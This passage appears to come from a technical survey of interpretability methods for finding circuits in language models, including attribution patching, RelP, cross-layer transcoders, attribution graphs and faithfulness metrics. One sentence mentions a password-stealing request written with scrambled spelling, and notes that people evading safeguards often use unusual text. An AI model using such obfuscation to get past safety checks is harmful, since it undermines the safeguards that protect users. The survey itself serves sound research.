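If the direct edge from A to C were left at the uncorrected 0.9, the graph would count the route through B twice, and its paths from A to C would add up to 1.3. If the total effect had been 0.4, there would be no direct edge. If it had been zero, the direct effect would be −0.4, and A would seem to have no influence on C even though it acts on C through two real routes, whose effects cancel out.

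The correction matters most in the residual stream, where a feature at one layer affects the next layer both directly and through the attention and MLP blocks in between. For each node in between, including the error nodes, Marks and colleagues subtract the product of the two gradients along the path through that node. They then multiply the result by the change in A and by the gradient of m with respect to C. The resulting edge score estimates how much A affects the model's answer through C.

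David Udell, who reimplemented the procedure for GPT-2 small, listed four routes by which the stream before a layer affects the stream after it: directly, through the attention block alone, through the MLP block alone, and through the attention block followed by the MLP block. The last route doesn't exist in Pythia models, because their attention and MLP blocks run in parallel. Anyone who applies the method to a different architecture has to work out the corrections again.

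### Plain gradients, integrated gradients and RelP

The node score above assumes the gradient stays constant as the feature moves from one value to the other. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(f − 2), where f is the feature's value, and m changes by the same amount as the neuron's output. If f goes from 0 to 5, m rises by 3. But at f = 0 the gradient is zero, because a tiny change leaves the neuron off, so the score is also zero. If f goes from 5 to 0 instead, the gradient is 1 and the score is −5, although the true change is −3.

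Integrated gradients average the gradient over several values between the two endpoints, and Marks and colleagues use ten. As f goes from 0 to 5, the gradient is 1 at six of those values and 0 at the other four, so the score is 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is correct. As f goes from 5 to 0, their ten values give −2.5, which is close to the correct −3.

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 30 sentences. Plain gradients were accurate for most features and error nodes, but they underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much better there, so the team used them for its circuits. However, the method can't handle two places in the model together if one feeds into the other, so the compute it needs grows with the model's depth as well as with the number of values.

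Relevance patching, or RelP, still needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the rules of that pass so that each nonlinear operation behaves like a linear one:

- A normalisation step divides a vector by a measure of its spread. RelP holds the divisor fixed.
- An attention head gives each position a weight. RelP holds the weights fixed.
- The nonlinear function in an MLP block lets through some fraction of each number. RelP holds the fraction fixed.
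- Some models, such as Llama, multiply pairs of numbers inside their MLP blocks. RelP halves the gradient through each of the two.

The halving prevents double counting when a unit feeds both of the numbers being multiplied. Suppose the unit has value a = 1 and the product is 3a × 2a = 6a². Setting a to zero removes 6 from the output. The gradient at a = 1 is 12, so the plain estimate is twice the true effect, and halving it corrects the error. If the unit feeds only one of the numbers, however, the product is 3a × 2. Setting a to zero still removes 6, but the plain estimate is now correct and RelP's estimate of 3 is too small.

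Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared plain gradients and RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI sentences in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for plain gradients and 0.956 for RelP. Plain gradients were close to useless there, even though they had worked for most features in Pythia 70M. On Pythia 70M's circuits for verb agreement, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with less computation.

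In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared RelP with integrated gradients on SAE features in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. RelP was slightly better for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not for SAEs trained on the residual stream. It helped most with circuits made of neurons.

RelP takes the quantities it holds fixed from the original prompt alone, so it makes the same mistakes as plain gradients on ReLU(f − 2). If attention weights are fixed, RelP also gives a unit no score for redirecting attention. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way, by turning the name movers' attention away from "John".

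| Method | What it holds fixed | Backward passes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | the gradient found on the original prompt | 1 | misjudges effects that start or level off between the two values |
| Integrated gradients | everything before the place under study | usually 10, repeated for places that feed into one another | averages over in-between values that may never occur in real text |
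| RelP | attention weights, normalisation divisors and the fractions let through by nonlinear functions | 1 | misses effects on attention and can halve the effect of a unit that feeds one side of a product |

All three methods estimate the effect of changing one node by itself. Like real patching, they can therefore give low scores to two features when either can produce the behaviour alone.

### Cross-layer transcoders

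An MLP block often sits between two SAEs, and the effect of one feature on another through that block depends on the rest of the text. A transcoder imitates the block by using a small number of active features to predict the block's output from its input. The nonlinear step then happens inside each feature, which is either active or not, and everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input can be made linear.

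Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders for this purpose. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature values there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

and the predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

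Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty on each feature levels off as its value grows, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one.

Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a concept that the model strengthens step by step shows up as a new feature at every step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn. If the model itself works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

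Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised error of about 22% and used an average of 235 features per token. They estimated that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

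Per-layer transcoders are a reasonable alternative to cross-layer ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically. They also compared making a graph sparse during training with deleting nodes afterwards, and found that a combination worked best. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

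### The replacement model for one prompt

Once the transcoder is trained, it can replace all the MLP blocks, and the result can be run as a model. For the 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so the rate over all text might differ. The two models disagree partly because small errors in early layers change the input to later ones and build up.

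To explain a particular answer, researchers build a local replacement model that is valid for only one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation steps, and the transcoder's error at every layer and position. They then hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values in the replacement model and add the recorded errors back as constants.

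The replacement model's output on that prompt then matches the original model's exactly. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the added errors would produce it even if the transcoder were untrained. In that case, the error nodes would contain all the interesting information.

With these quantities fixed, the only nonlinear step left is whether each feature passes its activation threshold. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

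A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the value of the source and w_s→t is the strength of all the direct routes between the two, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The target's value before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a feature might receive 1.2 from another feature, 0.3 from a word in the prompt and −0.2 from an error node. The sum is 1.3, so if the threshold is 1.0, the feature is active. Without the 1.2 the sum would be 0.1, and the feature would be silent.

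These edges need no correction for indirect paths, because the backward pass that computes w_s→t stops at every MLP output and so excludes routes through other features. In the three-node example, this calculation would give 0.5 for the edge from A to C.

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for saying D, A and G in the right places, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

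### Pruning and grouping by hand

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph has to be cut down. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much each node influences the output along all paths. For every node, they take the sizes of its incoming edges, ignoring plus and minus signs, and scale them so that they add up to 1. If the output receives edges of 3 and −1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If "Digital" supplies half of the input to the node with the larger share, its influence through that node is 0.375. With all the shares collected in a matrix A, the total influence over paths of every length is

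B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong inputs that cancel each other both count as influential.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and say they set them by hand to make the graphs manageable. For another acronym prompt, loosening the default threshold increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236. The score for how well the graph accounts for the inputs to its important nodes rose from 0.70 to 0.87.

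Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. In the "DAG" example, three features are active on "Digital", each for a different way of writing the word or a different context. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues combine the three into what they call a supernode. Depending on what they want to show, they group features that are active on similar text, promote similar outputs or have similar edges. They tried to automate this by clustering features with similar output directions or similar connections, but in 2025 no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

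Grouping features into supernodes depends heavily on the researcher's judgement. One supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers kept it because it seemed to play the same role as the others on that prompt. They didn't measure how coherent the groups are, and left readers to check whether the groups make sense.

Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues found their own labels more reliable than automatic ones, but even theirs could be wrong. For two-digit addition, they could run every possible sum and see exactly when a feature was active. One feature they had taken to represent "the sum ends in 5" turned out to represent "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Few other subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes elsewhere would be hard to notice.

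Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* skips the grouping but still relies on selection by hand. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a number above 11. They took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers, then discussed a subset they found clear or interesting to interpret. These examples show what kinds of features the method can find, but readers can't tell from them how many of the others were equally clear.

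### Intervening on the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. The last step is therefore to change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software library for doing this on small open models.

Cross-layer features complicate the experiment because each writes to many layers. If a researcher added a feature's direction at every layer, the early additions would change the later MLP outputs, and part of the effect would be counted twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead choose a range of layers, change the feature's contribution to each MLP output in that range, and keep the rest of each output unchanged. The model then runs normally from the last layer of the range onwards, except that its attention patterns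 stay fixed.

In the "DAG" example, the values of all the features in a supernode were reversed, so that a value of 2 became −2. Reversing the features for one word weakened the features for its initial. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for saying "DA", as the graph predicted.

Several choices make this check easier to pass. Reversing a feature's value is a larger change than removing the feature, and the changes apply to whole groups at once. Ameisen and colleagues also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect on the output. A success therefore supports the general direction of an arrow between two groups but doesn't confirm the size of any single edge.

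### How attention patterns form

Fixed attention patterns are the biggest gap in circuit tracing. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Its attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Induction heads find the word that came after the previous "Aunt", and older methods based on attention heads could show this.

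The same gap appears when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions that hold attention fixed can't fill this gap either. An attention weight depends on two positions, so a full account would need scores for pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Lindsey and colleagues mention a proposed extension that covers attention, but when they wrote, nobody had reproduced it on open models.

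In sparse feature circuits, the attention patterns can change, so the scores can include a feature's effect on them. But an edge into an attention block's output is a single number that combines the effect on where the heads attend with the effect on what they copy, so a reader can't separate the two.

### What the dictionary misses

Error nodes keep the totals correct, but they have no label, and in an attribution graph nothing leads into them. If an important step passes through an error node, the graph can't trace it back any further. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refuses, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. The transcoder probably does badly here because such text is rare in its training data. This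 is a problem for safety work because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways.

In sparse feature circuits, an error node can join the circuit like any other node if its score is high enough. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. A circuit can therefore keep much of the model's performance while relying partly on nodes that no one can interpret.

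### Features that matter by being silent

Attribution graphs show only active features, but sometimes the model's answer depends on a feature staying off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them.

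Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. Sparse feature circuits include this comparison whenever they are built from pairs of prompts. A feature that is inactive on one prompt and has the value 3 on the other can then get a high score. If only the prompt where the feature is inactive is used, with a replacement value of zero, the feature gets a score of zero.

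Pairs of prompts don't completely solve the problem of silent features. The edges into a silent feature come from gradients on the original prompt, where a tiny change upstream usually leaves the feature silent. The circuit may therefore include the feature but have no edges that explain what keeps it off.

### Beyond a single prompt

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, a record of the steps a program took in one run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. One feature Goodfire found with the 1711 prompt affects the answer only when the last two digits of the starting year are from 06 to 14, so the graph for a war that began in 1750 would have to contain other features.

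Feature splitting makes it harder to combine graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew. Two graphs can therefore look different even if the model did essentially the same thing both times.

One way around this is to study the fixed connections between features, which don't depend on the prompt. But all the features read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Many of the strongest connections are meaningless. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. However, this weighting hides suppression, because a feature that reliably turns another off is rarely active alongside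 it.

Sparse feature circuits are built from scores averaged over many examples, which can hide features that affect individual examples and merge separate mechanisms. A feature that raises m by 0.5 on half of the examples and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest has an average score of zero and drops out of the circuit. When Marks and colleagues built a circuit for predicting the word "to", it contained one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to", although a given sentence might use only one of them.

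## Testing whether a circuit explains the behaviour

A finished circuit is a hypothesis about which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit to see how much of the behaviour remains, and then ablating the circuit to see how much disappears.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference averaged over a set of prompts. Write m(M) for its value in the full model, m(∅) for its value when every unit is ablated, and m(C) for its value when only the circuit C is left intact. Then

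faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and everything else left intact:

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and 0.5 remains when everything is ablated. The circuit alone gives 3.3, and the model without the circuit gives 0.85. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

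completeness = (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1

The circuit alone keeps 80% of the behaviour, and the rest of the model keeps 10%. The second figure is the completeness score, which is best at zero.

Subtracting m(∅) prevents the circuit from getting credit for behaviour that survives without it. If the metric were still 3.0 after ablating everything, the same 3.3 would give a faithfulness of only 0.3. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is the simpler ratio m(C) / m(M).

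The two scores detect different mistakes. Suppose someone proposed that GPT-2 small's three name mover heads were the whole IOI circuit. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads take over. If the fully ablated model has no preference between the names, completeness would be about 0.95, which would show that the proposed circuit leaves out most of what can produce the answer.

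The whole model has perfect scores on both measures, so a circuit's scores mean little without its size. Small circuits are easier to read but often less faithful. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, for example, that the small circuits Marks and colleagues labelled by hand score only 0.21 on faithfulness.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, as it did when Nainani and colleagues repeated the names in the IOI prompts. A score above 1 means the ablation removed something that works against the answer, so the circuit matches the model less closely than one that scores exactly 1.

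### What replaces the ablated parts

Both scores depend on how the researcher ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then tested the IOI circuit again, changing one choice at a time:

- Ablating the connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially.
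- Replacing an activation with its value on one other sentence (resample ablation), instead of the average over many, lowered it.
- Ignoring the token positions at which the circuit says each head acts also lowered it.

Some combinations scored below 0% and others above 100%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, which specified both connections and positions, had a median score well above 100%.

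A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before computing a percentage, or compute a percentage for each prompt and then average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average difference. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, and those percentages average 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit. Its scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's logit difference was close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

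Accuracy can stay the same even when the logit difference falls sharply. If ablation lowers the difference from 4.0 to 0.5 on every prompt, the correct name still has the higher logit, so accuracy stays at 100%.

Zero ablation and resample ablation can lead to different conclusions about which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer built to run a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing an activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection into that head looks unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, so the same connection looks essential.

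Both results are correct because the two ablations test different claims. For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences assumes the model will produce a name and tests only how it picks the right one. Any report of a faithfulness score therefore needs to describe the ablation used, and scores from different procedures aren't comparable.

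### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can score well on average even if different units produce the behaviour on different prompts. It can also score well because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for both problems.

The experiments used five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage (CopyColors), and an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). Two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG (a form of integrated gradients), scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples per task. The units were whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) in one set of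 runs and individual MLP neurons in the other.

The top 10% of units formed the circuit for each example. The task circuit then contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. Li and Subramani measured three things:

- Reuse, their measure of consistency, is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If 21 of an example's 24 units belong to it, reuse for that example is 87.5%.
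- Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the task circuit, beyond the loss from ablating a random set of similar units, as a fraction of normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss when the other five tasks' circuits are ablated. If addition loses 60 points from its own circuit and 30 from the others, the gap is 30 points.

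They measured the accuracy losses on 200 further examples per task, using zero ablation.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. Under EAP-IG, ablating the circuit for science questions hurt addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit. In neuron circuits, the few neurons that recurred across examples mattered much more to their own task than to others, but about 96% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in fewer than half of the examples.

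The high reuse of components is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and the top 10% is 24 components. Under EAP-IG, the task circuit for addition consisted of 24 MLP blocks and no attention heads. When a circuit includes nearly every MLP block, it can hardly change from one example or task to another. Only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit, too few to form a random control set of the same kind, so the necessity figure for these components is probably too high.

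Another reason for caution is that components can recur across examples before a model is any good at the task. Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through training and found that component reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while accuracy stayed around chance for most of training.

Since Miller and colleagues had shown how much the choice of ablation can affect results, Li and Subramani repeated their main tests with mean ablation. The specificity gap under EAP-IG was still much larger for neurons (36.1 points) than for components (1.6 points). This is compatible with the earlier result because Miller and colleagues ablated nearly the whole model to test whether the circuit could work alone, which puts the model in a much stranger state than removing a circuit does. Comparisons between circuits under one procedure also seem more robust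 than any single circuit's score.

The choice of attribution method mattered more. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlapped by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Two circuits of 24 components have an overlap of 0.23 if they share nine. Changing the task changed the component circuit less than changing the method did, as the EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

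### Circuits of SAE features

One might have expected SAE features to combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. Like Marks and colleagues, they held the reconstruction error fixed. They again built circuits from the top 10%, this time of the features with a nonzero score on the example.

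The feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Component circuits had at least 91% reuse on every task. The specificity gap, expressed here as a percentage of each task's normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components.

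The one clear advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller. The average task circuit had 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons for similar necessity and specificity, so a reader would have about a tenth as many units to label.

The IOI results show why low reuse makes it hard to give a general account of a task. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing the probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. A list of the features common to all IOI prompts would therefore leave out the ones that select the name.

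Feature splitting could reduce reuse, since a concept divided among many narrow features will activate different ones on different examples. But when Li and Subramani switched to SAEs with four times as many features on three of the tasks, reuse stayed the same on two and fell only slightly on addition. Reconstruction error may also have affected the results. It reached 53% of the variance at layer 22, and ablating the features left in place whatever the error terms carry.

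These results come from one model and one family of SAEs. Li and Subramani didn't test cross-layer transcoders, models above 4 billion parameters, or tasks that need several steps or a long answer.

### Why unrelated tasks share components

The shared components may reflect the size of the units used in the analysis more than how the model works. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use entirely different ones. If the block counts as a single unit, it still appears in both circuits. Superposition would have the same effect inside an attention head.

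The other explanation is that the model reuses the same operations across tasks. Copying a word from earlier in the text is useful in many tasks, and learning it separately for each would waste capacity. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 Medium uses 78% of its IOI attention heads for a different task about coloured objects. If such reuse is common, a circuit that matters to several tasks may be correct, and its specificity gap is low because the model shares operations between those tasks.

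Li and Subramani looked at the 17 components that all six task circuits of Llama 3.2 3B share. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which they didn't analyse further. One of the three attention heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when there is nothing to retrieve. The other two attend to whichever words are relevant to the task at hand, which fits the second reading.

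For the MLP blocks, the neuron results favour the first reading, because different tasks' neuron circuits hardly overlap, except for the two sets of science questions. But in Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neurons or features still reduced accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the science questions by 26% to 31%. Some of that loss may come from real sharing and some from general damage to the model. Separating the two would require testing whether the same features inside a shared block have the same effect in both tasks.

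Under either interpretation, disabling a whole component to change one behaviour is likely to affect other behaviours too.

### The right output by the wrong route

Circuits built from transcoders can also mislead because the transcoder may compute the right answer in a different way from the model, and matching outputs can't rule this out. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, and concludes from this that poor transcoders don't explain why it found no circuit of a certain type. But a replacement model could choose the same token every time and still lack a circuit the original has, if it computes those tokens differently.

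In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a small network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. When trained on random lists, the transcoder learned the same method. Olah then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. The transcoder developed a feature just for p, although the original network processes p like any other list. This happened because the training favours sparsity, and the new feature can replace three others.

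The feature and the original network give different outputs when the input changes slightly. Suppose the feature outputs p multiplied by ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). When the input is p, the multiplier is 1 and the output is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9, the first three outputs of the original network are (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it scales together three numbers that the original network handles separately.

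The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes, exposes this kind of error. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original network's, and the special feature disappeared. He calls the note very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good account should leave out.

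*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made a similar comparison in Gemma 3 4B. The features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP block's, and the other features matched the block's Jacobian poorly. Part of that mismatch could be the superposition effect Olah describes, but the result suggests the problem extends beyond toy networks.

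Olah expected the damage to be limited, because a transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after every layer. He compares this to two sorting programs, which are probably running the same algorithm if their memory contents match after every step. This protection is weaker with cross-layer transcoders, because a feature at an early layer can write the results of later layers directly.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study that the ICML 2026 conference lists, demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where every input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

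e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If a and b were equal, e, f and i would all be 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the values for both layers. The resulting circuit runs straight from the inputs to i, as if the network looked the answer up in a table. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data learned the network's real second step.

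We can tell the two accounts apart by setting e to zero. With the inputs above, this gives i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 in the original network. According to the cross-layer circuit, i doesn't depend on e, so it should stay at 1.

The training penalty favours the shortcut because making an active feature write to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature. The penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output directions. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of two layers has a joined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features that each write with length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2.

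One reader of the study argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked the researchers to test inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that this would be useful, but replied that two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input. Another reader tried one of the proposed remedies, a separate penalty for each layer's output direction, on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. This is a single informal result, but it leaves open whether the penalty is the main cause.

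The evidence from real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the study's cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and looked like pure memorisation. Steering the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model does respond to them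 outside the memorised text.

This favours the per-layer account but does not prove it. No one knows the true mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoder. The two transcoders also came from different teams, so some of the difference between their results may have nothing to do with writing across layers.

### Several circuits can pass the same tests

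Even without a transcoder in between, more than one circuit may explain a model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own every time. They then interpreted each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every interpretation that fitted the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which are different algorithms with the same results.

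Méloux and colleagues found that interventions couldn't determine which of two candidate algorithms a small network used. For each algorithm, they looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the search on other small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Larger networks had more possible explanations, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

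The problem may be milder in language models, whose inputs vary far more than the four combinations of two bits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. The low overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits is also consistent with a model having several valid circuits per task, but it isn't direct evidence of this, because Li and Subramani tested whether removing those circuits does damage, not whether each one can produce the behaviour alone.

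Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that size didn't single out one explanation, and they saw no good reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. They suggest stricter tests that also require justifying every part left out of the circuit.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control the model, several explanations may be equally useful, as long as they make the same predictions. The two accounts of the XOR-and-AND network make the same predictions on all 16 inputs, but their predictions differ once someone changes e.

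## Whether the explained circuits are typical of ordinary text

A circuit can pass every test of faithfulness even if the method that found it rarely works. Before treating a published circuit as evidence about language models in general, a reader needs to know whether the prompt resembles ordinary text, whether the model was trained in the usual way, and whether the researchers chose the case because their method worked on it.

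A circuit found in an ordinarily trained model may not be typical of how that model handles ordinary text. GPT-2 small had ordinary training, but Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI) in it using sentences from 15 templates. Nobody knows how many other behaviours would have yielded as clear a circuit. Few published circuits explain a behaviour that researchers would call naturalistic, meaning one that an ordinarily trained model shows on ordinary text.

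### Five prompts in GPT-2 small

David Udell led a project to either fully explain some naturalistic behaviour with SAE features or show concretely how the attempt fails. His team built the circuits with their version of Marks and colleagues' method for GPT-2 small, scoring each feature by its estimated effect on the model's next-token loss.

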